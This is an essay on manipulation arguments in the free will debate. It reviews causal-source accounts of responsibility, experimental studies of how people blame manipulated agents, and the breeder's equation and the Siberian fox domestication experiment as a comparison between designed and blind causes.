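The definition does not require the source to have a mind, and De Marco notes that the view can apply to some cases without a manipulator. Deery and Nahmias discuss people who walk past someone in need while a lawnmower runs noisily nearby. If the noise has a stronger causal link to their behavior than their own decisions do, they may be less to blame. So on this account, Diana's intention matters only because it helps strengthen her causal link to the theft.

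A freak storm has a weak causal link to what its victim, Natalie, does, because a small change in the weather would have spared her. Natalie is therefore the source of the killing she commits. Deery and Nahmias say much the same of a random force field, which they consider no different from the ordinary causes that shape everyone. Tierney and Glick point out that incompatibilists often replace manipulators with such causes. If Deery and Nahmias must take the hard line whenever this happens, it is difficult to see how their answer is better than earlier soft-line replies.

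### The mob boss and the hitman

Tierney and Glick's main objection is that one person can have the more reliable causal link to an outcome while another has the more stable one. For example, a mob boss hires an assassin to kill an enemy. The assassin decides to poison the man's dinner on a Thursday evening, and does so.

The assassin's decision is more reliably linked to the murder than the boss's. She could have chosen another method, time or day, and each choice would have changed how the murder happened. The boss could only choose whether to hire someone, and whom.

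But the boss's decision has the more stable link. An assassin working for him will probably go through with the murder even if it rains, she catches a cold or her favourite film is on television, and if she failed, he could hire another. Tierney and Glick measure the strength of her own decision by setting the boss's order aside. Someone who had decided to kill for fun or for practice might easily stay at home because of the rain, a cold or a film.

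Neither decision beats the other on both counts. If this means that the murder has no source, neither the boss nor the assassin is responsible for it. That is hard to accept, since each would have been responsible if they had acted alone. Deery and Nahmias could avoid this by counting a decision as a source if, on at least one of the two counts, no other decision beats it. The boss and the assassin would then both be sources. But Ernie is level with Diana on reliability, so he would also be a source of his theft, and the account would no longer distinguish him from Bernie.

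Another option is to give one feature priority. If reliability comes first, only the assassin is responsible, merely because she had more ways to carry out the murder. If stability comes first, only the boss is responsible. Putting stability first suits the argument about Diana better, but Tierney and Glick use a car crash to show that this can lead us to blame the wrong culprit. A distracted driver hits a pothole and crashes, and both the pothole and the distraction were necessary for the crash. The pothole might have caused a crash in more circumstances than the distraction would, but we still blame the driver.

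Restricting sources to people doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a truck was also involved, and its momentum would have led to the accident in an even wider range of conditions. The truck's driver was alert and driving safely. Yet if stability determines the source, she is the source of the crash and the distracted driver is not.

Perhaps a person who is not the source is still responsible, but less so. The distracted driver would then deserve less blame because of the pothole. But distracted drivers often crash into things, and the existence of those things doesn't partly excuse the drivers. Or perhaps being a source is itself a matter of degree. This makes sense of the murder, since the boss and the assassin could both be sources, one more than the other. But Ernie and Bernie would be sources to the same degree, as their equal scores in the invented example illustrate. Diana might be more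 responsible than Ernie without making him less responsible than Bernie.

Diana's share would reduce Ernie's only if responsibility were a fixed quantity that people had to divide. Tierney and Glick point out that many philosophers reject this idea and think several people can each be fully responsible for what they do together. Torek agrees that responsibility usually multiplies when people pursue a goal together.

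The objection seems weakest where it sets the boss's order aside. The assassin knows about the order, and it is one of her reasons for killing. If we count it as part of her decision, her link to the murder becomes at least as stable as the boss's and remains more reliable. But then only she is the source, and the boss escapes blame. Tierney and Glick add that we could arrange the model to give whatever verdict seems right, but then we would be using our beliefs about responsibility to build a model that is supposed to determine who is responsible.

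De Marco and Cyr see the same problem in Sally's case. The psychologists want her to kill George, but she decides when and how to do it, just as the assassin does. If the boss is not clearly the source of the murder he ordered, the psychologists are not clearly the source of the murder Sally commits.

Tierney and Glick conclude that we can use causal strength to decide where to step in if we want to change what happens. Filling in the pothole may be the best way to prevent another crash, but we can't infer from this who is to blame for the last one. Buckareff notes in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that Woodward presents interventionism as a theory about how scientists should reason about causes, and denies that it is a theory of what causation is. Such a theory could still help explain why manipulation excuses people, but Deery and Nahmias need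 a reason to think that blame depends on which cause has the strongest link.

### Manipulators who succeed by luck

De Marco and Cyr accept that the mob boss presents a serious challenge, but they test the account differently. Fledgling Neurosurgeon, their name for the novice who operated on Nelida, succeeded only by luck, so his decision is only weakly linked to the killing. Nelida deliberates well and, we can suppose, is an excellent shot, so her decision is strongly linked to it. She is the source of the killing, so on this account she has no excuse.

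Deery and Nahmias accept this kind of result. In their later work on prediction, they say that people are far less likely to excuse someone if the manipulator had no more control over the outcome than an ordinary physical event would. This is plausible for a goddess who alters a zygote and gets lucky, because the man she creates grows up normally, but less plausible for Nelida, who lost her whole character during one operation. Deery and Nahmias cite experiments in support, but De Marco and Cyr doubt that the results apply to such drastic changes.

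A better reply is that being the source of an act is necessary for responsibility but not sufficient. Nelida could fail another requirement, such as having had a chance to assess her new values. But Sally fails it too, however skilled her psychologists were. Deery and Nahmias's own requirement would then be needed only to excuse people like Ernie.

Mac's machine raises a different problem. In the version De Marco and Cyr call Random Machine Induction, Claudia was not his target. If the coffee cup had fallen a split second later, the signal would have missed her, so her own decision is the source of the killing.

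In Lucky Machine Induction, where she was his target, Mac would have tried again at her house if the signal had missed, and he would have programmed a different signal if he had wanted her to do something else. His decision to manipulate her therefore has a strong link to the killing, and in this version he seems to be the source. This account, like Yaffe's, treats the two versions differently.

Deery and Nahmias could reply that Mac's plan to go to Claudia's house was never carried out. They make a similar point about Frankfurt's story, saying that Black's decision to do nothing was not an actual cause of Jones's choice. De Marco and Cyr answer by pointing to Black's earlier decision to make sure that Jones shot Smith. On Deery and Nahmias's definition, X causes Y if intervening on X would reliably change Y in at least one state of the model. If Jones had wavered, Black's earlier decision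 would have determined whether Jones fired. So this decision seems to count as a cause of the shooting and to be strongly linked to it.

The comparison with Black also leads to an odd result in another version of the case. Suppose a second man, Tom, has an identical machine, and his truck hits the rumble strip instead of Mac's. By the time Mac reaches Claudia's house, he has nothing left to do. If Black is not the source of Jones's act, then Mac is not the source of Claudia's, and Tom's accident is too weakly linked to her act to be its source. Claudia would then be responsible if Tom's truck hit the rumble strip, but not if Mac's did.

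One way to avoid this is to consider only the process that actually operated. A falling cup sent the signal, so Mac's backup plan would not strengthen his link to the killing. Diana would still be the source of Ernie's theft, because she used her knowledge to choose the zygote. Claudia would be responsible in every version. This view is consistent, but it leaves her without the excuse that many readers think she has.

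The account can cover some results that nobody intended, such as Sally's killing of Henry. De Marco and Cyr compare the case to that of Joe, who doesn't know that using hot water in the kitchen takes it from the shower, but may still be the causal source of Rachel's cold shower. But if Henry only happened to pass Sally's window at the wrong moment, the psychologists' link to his death is weak.

### A choice that nothing determines

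De Marco and Cyr use the name Parallel Sally for the version of Sally's story in which determinism is false and she could kill either George or his son. Suppose she kills George, as the psychologists hoped. Without them, neither killing would have occurred to her.

The psychologists could not make sure that she chose George, so their causal link to his death seems weaker than the link between her own decision and his death. On Deery and Nahmias's account, she is the source of the killing. De Marco and Cyr find it plausible that she is not fully responsible, and the same seems true if she kills the son instead.

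Deery and Nahmias could say that the psychologists are the source of her killing *someone* in the household, while she is the source of her choice of victim. She would then be less responsible for becoming a murderer than for choosing George over his son. This division of blame is reasonable, but it makes her responsibility depend on how we describe her act.

Parallel Sally also raises a problem for libertarians, who are incompatibilists but believe that people act freely. In *Manipulation Arguments and Libertarian Accounts of Free Will*, Cyr surveys the conditions that various libertarians have proposed and argues that a manipulated agent in an indeterministic world can meet them. He concludes that manipulation arguments divide believers in freedom and responsibility from sceptics about both, not compatibilists from incompatibilists. If he is right, a libertarian who excuses Parallel Sally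 must also find something wrong with her choice other than that it was determined.

A manipulator could get around the indeterminacy by watching Sally and intervening if she was about to choose the wrong victim. Deery and Nahmias agree that such a watcher could guarantee an act even if determinism were false. But they say that these cases distort how we see determinism by making it seem that an outcome will occur whatever else happens and whatever the agent tries. Determinism doesn't imply this, since a different attempt could lead to a different result.

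### Whether determinism fixes a path

Torek develops a related difference between manipulation and determinism. Adapting arguments by Ismael and the philosopher Carl Hoefer, he claims that a manipulator fixes a path through someone's life that doesn't depend on what that person does, whereas determinism does not. Deery and Nahmias allow that events in Bernie's distant past caused his theft and argue that their links to it are weaker than his own. Torek thinks they concede too much. His argument runs as follows:

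1. The weather and probably the brain can magnify tiny differences. Only a description of the past in microscopic detail could settle what Bernie will do thirty years later.
2. At this level, our best deterministic theories of physics work in both directions. A complete description of the present settles the past as well as the future.
3. So if Bernie had left the wallet alone and the laws had been the same, the microscopic state of the world thirty years earlier would have been different.
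4. Interventionist causation runs only from cause to effect, so a link that runs in both directions is not a causal one.
5. The past limits Bernie's control only if it would have been the same whatever he did. In its microscopic detail, it would not have been.

This does not mean that Bernie causes or controls the past. Torek gives the example of Alice, who leaves for work at eight o'clock and stirs the air by her front door. Two weeks later, a certain snowflake blows off an Antarctic ice shelf. If she had left a second earlier or later, a different snowflake would have blown away. The laws of nature tie her leaving to a future event she has no control over, but nobody would argue that she therefore can't control when she leaves. Torek thinks the argument from the distant past is no better.

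Torek contrasts this with Diana, whom he first treats as a goddess outside the physical world. Her decision would have been the same however Ernie deliberated, and if one motive had not led him to steal, she could have used another. Bernie's upbringing would also have been the same whatever he later did, but on Torek's view it did not settle whether he would steal. His microscopic past did settle it, but would have been different if he had acted differently. Only Diana's decision both settles the theft and would have been the same whatever the thief did. Torek says she "usurps" Ernie's control.

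An incompatibilist can accept that Bernie's past would have been different if he had left the wallet alone. If the past and the laws together entail the theft, one or the other must have been different without it. But this doesn't give Bernie any power over the past, which the incompatibilist says he needs in order to act otherwise. Alice's case seems harmless partly because we don't think a later snowflake explains why she left when she did, whereas earlier events do seem to explain why Bernie stole. Torek replies that we learned our idea of the past from larger events and are applying it to microscopic ones.

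The contrast with Ernie also depends on Diana being outside physics. If she is a physical being who knows Ernie's future in microscopic detail, the same two-way laws connect her to him, and she too would have been in a different state if he had left the wallet alone. Torek then has to distinguish Ernie from Bernie by relying on his more doubtful claim that Diana would either lack the knowledge she needs or absorb Ernie's thinking into her own.

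## What people judge when only the source of influence changes

Philosophers who discuss these cases often guess how readers will respond. De Marco and Cyr, for example, suspect that anyone who excuses Sally will also excuse Nelida, whose surgeon succeeded by luck. Experimenters can test such guesses by giving different groups versions of a story that differ in one respect, then comparing the groups' answers. Björnsson and Pereboom point out in *Traditional and Experimental Approaches to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* that free will and moral responsibility have been popular topics in this kind of research from the start.

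### A famine caused on purpose

In *Manipulating morality* (2015), Phillips and Shaw tested whether a manipulator's intention affects blame when the manipulated people know nothing about it. They recruited 78 adults through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each read one of two stories about a small Eastern European country in the 1950s.

In one story, the government secretly plans to use industrial workers to start a war. It destroys farm machinery and burns food stores, and the country goes hungry. A group of workers hears on the government news channel that a neighbouring village has food to spare. They raid the village, steal food and kill innocent people, just as the government planned. In the other story, the government is trying to make the country richer and destroys the machinery and stores by mistake. The workers face the same famine, hear the same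 news and carry out the same raid, but the government neither expected nor wanted it.

Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the workers should be blamed. The average rating was 4.35 when the government had planned the raid and 5.32 when it had not. If the two stories made no difference to blame, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one in a hundred such studies (p = .008).

The governments differ in more than their intentions, since one is malicious and the other incompetent. Phillips and Shaw therefore ran a second study, with 334 participants, in which the government plots a raid in both versions. Its news channel reports that the village of Shaki has spare food. The workers then raid either Shaki, as the government planned, or Nobi, a village on the opposite side of the country. Participants blamed the workers less on average for raiding Shaki (3.89) than for raiding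 Nobi (4.27, p = .041).

Phillips and Shaw conclude that the effect depends on the act precisely matching the intention. But the workers who attack Nobi have heard nothing about food there, so their hunger is a weaker excuse for that raid, whatever the government wanted. This could explain the small gap. De Marco and Cyr also note that nobody in these stories undergoes a radical change of values, so we can learn little from the results about someone like Sally.

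The workers know nothing about the government's intention, yet it affects how much people blame them. Phillips and Shaw argue that this is because the intention makes the government seem to control the workers. In a third study, 123 people read the original two stories and rated how much they agreed that the government made the workers attack, that it caused them to attack, and that they attacked because of the government. Agreement averaged 5.02 when the government had planned the raid and 3.98 when it had not.

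Phillips and Shaw then used mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. About a third of the reduction in blame went through the ratings of what the government caused. This evidence was thin, because the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.608 to −0.007 and barely excluded zero. The reverse explanation is that people first blame the workers less and then decide that the government must have caused the attack. The interval for this explanation ran from −0.002 to 0.328 and barely included zero.

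Alternatively, people might treat blame as a fixed quantity, so that blaming the government more leaves less blame for the workers. To test this, Phillips and Shaw added three new pairs of stories. In the larger of two studies, with 405 participants, the manipulator's intention lowered the manipulated person's blame by 0.73 points. Ratings of whether the manipulator *made* the person act accounted for about 0.49 of this, while ratings of how wrongly the manipulator had acted accounted for almost none. So people don't seem merely to be transferring blame to the manipulator, a possibility Mele wanted to rule out by supposing that Diana was mad.

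Readers might also imagine that a deliberate famine is more severe than an accidental one. In a final study of 300 people, half rated whether the situation caused the person to act, and their ratings were much the same whether or not anyone had created the situation on purpose. The other half rated whether the manipulator made the person act, and their ratings averaged 5.27 when the manipulator had created the situation on purpose and 3.51 otherwise.

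Phillips and Shaw infer that people see the manipulator as controlling the other person from a distance. But in the studies with the new stories, participants rated blame before they rated causes, so those who had just excused the workers may have been repeating that excuse when they agreed that the government "made" the workers attack.

Earlier experiments by Lagnado and Channon found no comparable effect. In one of their stories, a woman gives her sick husband an overdose and calls an ambulance, but the ambulance centre ignores the call and he dies. Participants did not blame the ambulance centre any less when the overdose was deliberate. Phillips and Shaw suggest that this is because she intended her husband's death but did not intend the centre to ignore her. If they are right, an intention reduces another person's blame only when it is about what that person does.

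### Adding one feature at a time

The government that planned the famine acted on purpose, foresaw the raid and wanted it. Murray and Lombrozo (2017) separated such features in seven experiments, each with 480 participants, in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*.

In one of the six stories, Cedric is having breakfast outdoors in Manhattan when something falls from a skyscraper into a cup of coffee at his table. The businessman opposite jumps up and knocks the table over. Cedric falls backwards, hits his head and dies.

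In the simplest version, a pigeon drops a nut. In others, a tourist drops the nut by accident, throws it away because it is bad, or drops it to fluster the businessman or to kill Cedric. In the most extreme version, the tourist drops a pill that makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone, and the tourist foresees that the victim will be Cedric. The versions also differ in whether the businessman is only startled or jumps up in order to kill Cedric.

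Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far the businessman caused the death, acted of his own free will, deserved blame and was morally responsible. Murray and Lombrozo averaged these four ratings into one score. The table gives the average score across all six stories for the second agent, who plays the businessman's role in each. For each experiment, it uses the versions in which this agent acted most purposefully. The significance tests cover all versions unless stated otherwise.

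| Feature added to the first cause | Score without it | Score with it | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the features below | 5.74 | 3.52 | p < .001 |
| Being human | 2.77 | 2.75 | p = .919 |
| Acting intentionally | 3.96 | 3.63 | p = .057 |
| Foreseeing the second agent's act | 3.92 | 4.20 | p = .090 |
| Intending the second agent's act | 5.83 | 5.47 | p = .001 |
| Intending the death | 5.44 | 4.87 | p = .126 overall; p = .008 if the second agent also intended it |
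| Bypassing the second agent's reasoning | 5.42 | 3.63 | p < .001 |

Being human, acting intentionally and foreseeing the other's act had no significant effect by the usual standard of p < .05. Acting intentionally came close to significance, but Murray and Lombrozo say that the effect, if real, is probably small. Foresight slightly *raised* the second agent's score.

In the foresight experiment, the tourist foresaw that the businessman would jump up but not that Cedric would die, whereas Diana foresees the wrongful act itself. Two versions from later experiments come closer to Diana's case. The tourist wants to fluster the businessman in both, but foresees Cedric's death in only one. When the businessman meant to kill, his average score was 5.47 if the tourist did not foresee the death and 5.44 if the tourist did. When the businessman did not mean to kill, his score was 3.59 either way.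 Murray and Lombrozo do not make this comparison, and it involves people from separate experiments, but it provides no evidence that foresight alone excuses anyone.

The second agent's score fell by about a third of a point when the first agent intended his act. It seemed to fall by more than half a point when the first agent intended the death, but this result is less secure. In two experiments, Murray and Lombrozo used the case in which a tourist drops a nut to kill Cedric. The businessman scored 4.87 in one and 5.42 in the other, although the versions were meant to be the same. The higher score is almost exactly what he received when the tourist did not intend the death. The drugged businessman's scores varied less, at 3.52 and 3.63 in the two experiments that included him.

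Murray and Lombrozo also found that the intentions of the second agent, the businessman, affected how much people blamed the first, the tourist. When the tourist wanted only to fluster the businessman but foresaw the death, the tourist's blame score was 5.74 if the businessman also merely foresaw it and 5.13 if the businessman meant to kill. Manipulation can't explain this difference, because the businessman had no influence over the tourist. People may give each person a lower score whenever someone else in the chain of events intends the same result. The first agent's intentions affected the second agent's score significantly more than the reverse only in the two experiments that involved bypassing.

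Murray and Lombrozo explain both effects by how firmly an outcome depends on each person's state of mind, an idea close to Deery and Nahmias's account of causal sources. When the second agent meant to kill, his score fell below the midpoint of 4 only if someone had bypassed his reasoning. They conclude that people accept the first step of the manipulation argument only for manipulation that involves bypassing, and that the no-difference premise is false in exactly those cases because determinism doesn't involve bypassing.

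This is a good reply to an incompatibilist who begins with the drugged businessman or with Sally. It doesn't help with Ernie, because Diana bypasses nothing when she creates him.

### The missing accident

Deery and Nahmias cite both sets of experiments to defend their account, but De Marco and Cyr are not persuaded. In Murray and Lombrozo's first experiment, the drug gives one businessman a sudden desire to kill. The other businessman, splashed because of a pigeon, is already the sort of man who would rather kill someone than be scalded. The first man undergoes a much bigger change, so his lower score may be due to that change and not to the tourist.

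The last experiment helps separate these explanations. The tourist intends Cedric's death whether he drops the pill or the nut, so his intention can't explain the gap between 3.63 and 5.42. Bypassing can explain it, although readers may also be reacting to the undrugged man's vicious character.

The Manhattan story has no version in which the drug falls into the coffee by accident. A score close to 3.6 on such a version would suggest that bypassing is enough to excuse him, and a much higher score would suggest that the tourist's involvement matters too.

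Feltz varied the source of influence in Pereboom's stories about Professor Plum. In some versions manipulators implanted Plum's desires, and in others a brain tumour produced them. Murray and Lombrozo report that people excused Plum significantly less when the cause was a tumour. His average score for freedom, responsibility and blame fell below the midpoint only when another agent deliberately implanted his desires. If the stories were otherwise well matched, the presence of an intending manipulator itself made people excuse Plum more. This is the best experimental evidence here for a manipulator-focused account of how people judge, though it concerns implanted desires rather than original design.

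*The Four-Case Argument and the Existential/Universal Effect* proposes a different explanation: people judge Plum, in Pereboom's stories, less free and responsible partly because he is the only person in his universe whom anyone has manipulated. If so, being singled out may be part of what excuses him. Determinism applies to everyone, but a blind cause such as a freak storm can affect only one person, so this proposal does not separate manipulators from blind causes.

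### Acting on one's real values

Some researchers explain verdicts by what people believe about the agent rather than the manipulator. Cova's *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start* describes two studies by Sripada, who used a story about a man named Bill. A scientist, Dr Z, hates Mrs White and takes the infant Bill from an orphanage. Dr Z raises Bill himself, rewarding the right behaviour and scripting the major events of his childhood, so that Bill will want her dead. He has already done this successfully with five other children. Bill grows up, thinks calmly about what he wants, kills Mrs White and wholeheartedly endorses what he has done.

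Participants held this Bill less responsible than a Bill on whom Dr Z never carried out his plan. They also tended to doubt that the killing reflected who he was "deep down inside", and in the statistical analysis this doubt helped explain their verdicts. Sripada uses the term "deep self" for a person's real, deeply held values.

In his second study, Sripada added a paragraph saying that Bill had learned the difference between right and wrong, knew the truth about Mrs White and had core values that permitted killing her. Most participants now said that he killed her of his own free will, even though Dr Z's intention, foresight and control were the same as before. So for most of them, being the product of someone's successful plan was not enough to make Bill unfree.

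Björnsson objects that ratings of the deep self account for only part of the effect of manipulation. Cova replies that questions about who someone is "deep down" are hard to answer precisely. In his simulations, measurement errors left part of the effect unexplained even when the deep self was its only cause.

Cova then tested whether manipulation reduces blame for a bad act more than credit for a good one. The prediction came from other research suggesting that people find it easier to believe that someone is good deep down than that he is thoroughly bad. Cova gave 391 people versions of the story in which Bill either kills or saves Mrs White. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated Bill's responsibility for the killing at an average of 1.29 when Dr Z had raised him and 2.61 when Dr Z had not. For the rescue, the averages were 1.31 and 1.44.

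This counts against Waller's principle as a description of how people judge, because the principle reduces praise as well as blame. But the result depends on which question people answered. When Cova asked whether Bill acted of his own free will, Dr Z's plan lowered the average from 2.52 to 0.65 for the killing and from 2.38 to 0.88 for the rescue. People thought the rescuer was much less free but hardly less deserving of credit. Cova also found that many participants took "morally responsible" for the rescue to mean that Bill had a duty to carry it out.

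### A goddess who creates or only predicts

Dr Z works on a child after birth, but Cova next tested stories closer to Ernie's, in which a goddess named Diane makes a zygote and never interferes again. His first zygote study kept 532 participants after checks on their attention and understanding. Some read that Diane knew for certain that the resulting man would kill his aunt for her money, and others read that she thought it 95 per cent likely. In a third version, she decided not to create a future bank robber, and the killer was born in the ordinary way.

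People's average rating of the killer's responsibility was 1.90 when she created him with certain knowledge, 2.23 when she was less sure and 2.73 when she had no part in making him. The first two averages did not differ significantly, but both differed from the third. When the man instead gave his inheritance to found a homeless shelter, the ratings did not differ significantly across the three versions.

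A designer lowered blame for the killing but did not remove it. Of those who read that the designer was certain, 86 per cent still gave the killer a score above the midpoint of zero. The designer's certainty did not seem to have any special importance.

Cova's second study separated making a person from predicting what he will do. Its 1,111 participants read that a man finds a wallet containing $500 and either keeps it or returns it. Diane either creates his zygote or notices that his mother has just become pregnant and leaves things alone. In each case, she is either certain what he will do or thinks it 67 per cent likely. These are the average responsibility scores for keeping the wallet:

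| | Diane is certain | Diane thinks it 67 per cent likely |
|---|---|---|
| **Diane creates him** | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| **Diane only predicts** | 0.92 | 1.11 |

The differences between the four versions were not significant. Cova wondered whether the mere presence of a goddess who could have prevented the theft was lowering all the scores, so he recruited more people and gave them a story with no goddess. In that story, the man who kept the wallet scored 1.25, significantly more than the 0.85 he received when Diane created him knowing for certain what he would do. The scores for returning the wallet, 1.87 without the goddess and 1.82 with her, did not differ significantly.

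If Cova's suspicion is right, some of the apparent effect of being designed may come from the presence of someone powerful who let the act happen. However, Murray and Lombrozo cite a study by Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter in which people treated actual manipulation differently from perfect prediction, which only makes manipulation possible.

Cova's stories also never say that Diane wants the man to do what he does, only that she creates him knowing he will do it. Mele's Diana, by contrast, makes Ernie *because* she wants a certain event to occur. Some of Cova's participants may have assumed that Diane wanted the man to act as he did, and others may have pictured someone more like the regretful goddess. The experiments therefore test creation with foresight. People might excuse the man more if they read that Diane made him in order to have his aunt killed.

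### What these judgements can settle

Experiments are a good way to test claims about what people find obvious. The argument from Ernie's case begins with the judgement that he is not responsible, and Cova concludes that most people don't share that judgement. Mele had already questioned how much untutored people's judgements show about complicated theoretical questions. He would prefer to ask people who have thought long and hard about freedom and responsibility but remain undecided about compatibilism.

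Cova replies that responsibility is an everyday notion that comes from attitudes and practices older than philosophy, so a theory that ignores ordinary judgement may no longer be about responsibility. He adds that Mele expected some undecided philosophers to excuse Ernie for poisoning his aunt, but perhaps to react differently if Ernie had instead donated $200 to a homeless shelter. Cova's first zygote study found a similar pattern among ordinary people. This is weak evidence about philosophers, because Cova compares his data with Mele's prediction about them, not with their answers.

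A lower average blame rating does not necessarily mean that people excuse the manipulated man. If they blame him less but still hold him responsible, their judgments support Waller's modest claim, but not the stronger verdict that manipulation arguments usually need, which is that he is not responsible at all.

The experiments cannot tell us whether people are right to respond as they do. If the government's intention really does lead people to blame the workers less, a philosopher with a manipulator-focused view can say that people have noticed something important. But Greene and Cohen have argued that a manipulator's intentions are irrelevant when the agent faces the same situation either way, so on their view people are making a mistake. De Marco and Cyr treat agreement with such intuitions as only one point in a theory's favour.

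The same limit applies to Murray and Lombrozo's reply to the manipulation argument. Their results suggest that bypassing leads people to excuse the drugged businessman. An incompatibilist can accept this and still claim that the businessman is not responsible because causes beyond his control determined his act.

Pereboom suggests that people excuse manipulated agents because a manipulator makes hidden causes visible. But a brain tumour described in a story is just as visible as a team of neuroscientists, and in Feltz's study people excused the man with the tumour less than the man the neuroscientists manipulated. Visibility therefore can't be the whole explanation, although an incompatibilist may still think that people were wrong to blame the man with the tumour.

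## Evolution: selection with nobody choosing

Most of the blind causes discussed so far, such as storms and tumours, affect only one person. Natural selection has helped shape everyone, including how easily they lose their temper and how much they care for their children. Animal breeders produce similar changes on purpose, so we can compare a chooser with a blind cause using real cases instead of invented ones.

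LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* gives three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must differ in some trait, the difference must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and their offspring must inherit some of it. Suppose some birds guard their eggs more persistently than others. If guarded eggs hatch more often and the young inherit some of their parents' persistence, the next generation will guard its eggs more persistently on average. Aggression can spread in the same way if fighters win more mates, or become rarer if fighting kills them before they breed.

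### The breeder's equation

A short formula, the breeder's equation, predicts the effect of one generation of selection:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the average score of the animals that become parents minus the average of their whole generation. h², the heritability, is the share of that difference that reappears in their offspring. R, the response, is the change in the average from one generation to the next.

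Suppose a herd of deer has an average calmness score of 50, and a breeder mates only deer whose scores average 60. The selection differential, S, is 60 − 50 = 10. If the heritability is 0.3, the response to selection, R, is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the next generation's average is 53. The average doesn't reach 60 because some of the chosen deer were calm for reasons their fawns don't inherit, such as a quiet early life.

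Suppose there is no breeder, and predators kill the deer that panic and run from the herd. If the same deer survive to breed and have the same number of fawns, S is still 10 and the next average is still 53. The equation has no term for intention, so a breeder's intention affects the result only by helping to determine S.

Nobody has to draw a line between parents and the rest, either. *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter on the equation, shows that S equals the covariance between a trait and relative fitness, which is an animal's number of offspring divided by the average number. Suppose half the deer score 40, and the other, calmer half score 60 and leave three times as many fawns. If we count each parent once for every fawn, the parents' average is 55, so S is 5 and the next generation's average is 51.5.

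*Short-term Changes in the Mean* notes that natural selection can work against a breeder's choice. Suppose half the chosen deer score 55 for calmness and half score 65, but the calmer half leave only one fawn for every four from the others. The parents' average, weighted by number of fawns, falls from 60 to 57, and the next generation averages 52.1 instead of 53. The change is smaller than the breeder intended because it depends on how many offspring each chosen animal leaves.

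The equation is an approximation that assumes offspring scores rise in a straight line with parents' scores and that the average would stay the same without selection. *An exact form of the breeder's equation* adds that natural selection can seem to produce a response when it hasn't, because parents' fitness and their offspring's traits can be linked in other ways. For example, deer in a rich valley might leave more fawns, and the fawns might be calmer just because they are well fed. A breeder can reduce this problem by keeping all the animals in the same conditions.

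Artificial and natural selection can both produce large changes. According to LibreTexts, plant breeders in Illinois raised the average oil content of a line of corn from 4.7% in 1896 to 22.1% in 2004. With nobody choosing, the average weight of red deer trapped on the island of Jersey fell from an estimated 200 kg to 36 kg within 6,000 years.

### Breeding foxes for tameness

In 1959, the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began an experiment in Siberia to see what would happen if he bred foxes only for tameness. Trut (1999), who joined the experiment at the start and later ran it, describes its first forty years in *Early Canid Domestication*.

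Belyaev started with 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a commercial fur farm in Estonia. Every month, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. When the foxes reached sexual maturity, the team graded them and bred only the tamest. In the years before Trut's article, the team usually bred no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. The team did not train the foxes and strictly limited their contact with people, so that any change in temperament would come from breeding.

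To separate inheritance from upbringing, the researchers gave newborn pups to other mothers and transplanted embryos between mothers that reacted differently to people. They estimated that about 35% of the variation in the foxes' defensive reactions was genetic, which is close to the heritability in the deer example.

By the sixth generation, some foxes were so friendly that the team had to add a new top grade, the "domesticated elite". These foxes whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. They made up 18% of pups by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth, and 70 to 80% of the experimental population when Trut wrote. The researchers have also bred foxes for aggression. *The silver fox domestication experiment* (Dugatkin, 2018) reports that in one part of the brain, more than a hundred genes differ in activity between the tame and aggressive lines.

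The foxes also changed in ways the team had not selected for. From about the eighth generation, some had white patches, and later some had floppy ears, curled tails or shorter legs. Their stress hormone levels also fell. Belyaev had expected side effects like these, because he thought genes affecting tameness also affected hormones and early development.

The team also expected to produce foxes that could breed twice a year. A few females mated out of season, but none of the resulting pups survived to adulthood.

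### Doubts about the founding foxes

Trut herself says that the founders were already tamer than their wild relatives, so Dugatkin's description of them as effectively a population of wild foxes is misleading. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces them to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. A photograph from 1922 shows a fur promoter holding a fox.

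Lord and colleagues argue that many of the traits people attributed to selection for tameness already existed on these farms. The table gives the figures they collected for the Siberian foxes.

| Trait | Foxes bred for tameness | Unselected foxes | Already present in Canada? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
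| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

White patches were much more common in the tame line, but selection for tameness may not have caused them. Both lines came from few animals, so chance alone could have made a trait common in one and rare in the other. Lord and colleagues also found no evidence that, within the tame line, the tamer foxes were more likely to have these traits.

Trut disputes the criticism in Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*, but accepts that a small percentage of the fur-farm foxes were not very fearful or aggressive. Lord, Larson and Karlsson, replying to other critics in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, say that nobody has yet rigorously tested whether domestication produces a standard set of traits.

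None of this undermines the main result about temperament. Lord and colleagues accept that the foxes' behaviour changed and that the difference is heritable. They think it changed quickly because some founders already had the tendencies Belyaev wanted. But their criticism makes it harder to say who or what was responsible for a fox's white patch, and we couldn't tell by examining the fox. Canadian farmers bred for white markings on purpose, Belyaev may have made them more common by breeding for tameness, and chance may account for the rest.

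### What natural selection lacks

Trut says that whether people intended to domesticate animals is in many ways "beside the point", since natural selection would have continued whatever they chose. That is reasonable if we want to explain how dogs came to differ from wolves. But it doesn't settle whether having a designer affects responsibility, because two processes can produce the same animal while differing in intent, foresight and control.

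Natural selection has no intent, because nothing in the process represents a result in advance and aims at it. In the wild, the selection differential S is just the difference between two averages.

Selection has no foresight either. Biologists often picture a population on a landscape of hills, where its position represents its average trait and its height represents its average fitness. If conditions stay the same, selection moves the population uphill until it reaches the nearest peak. There may be a higher peak across a valley, but selection won't move the population down through the valley to reach it. A breeder who knew about the higher peak could keep the less fit animals alive for a few generations until their descendants were climbing again, and Diana has much more foresight than the breeder.

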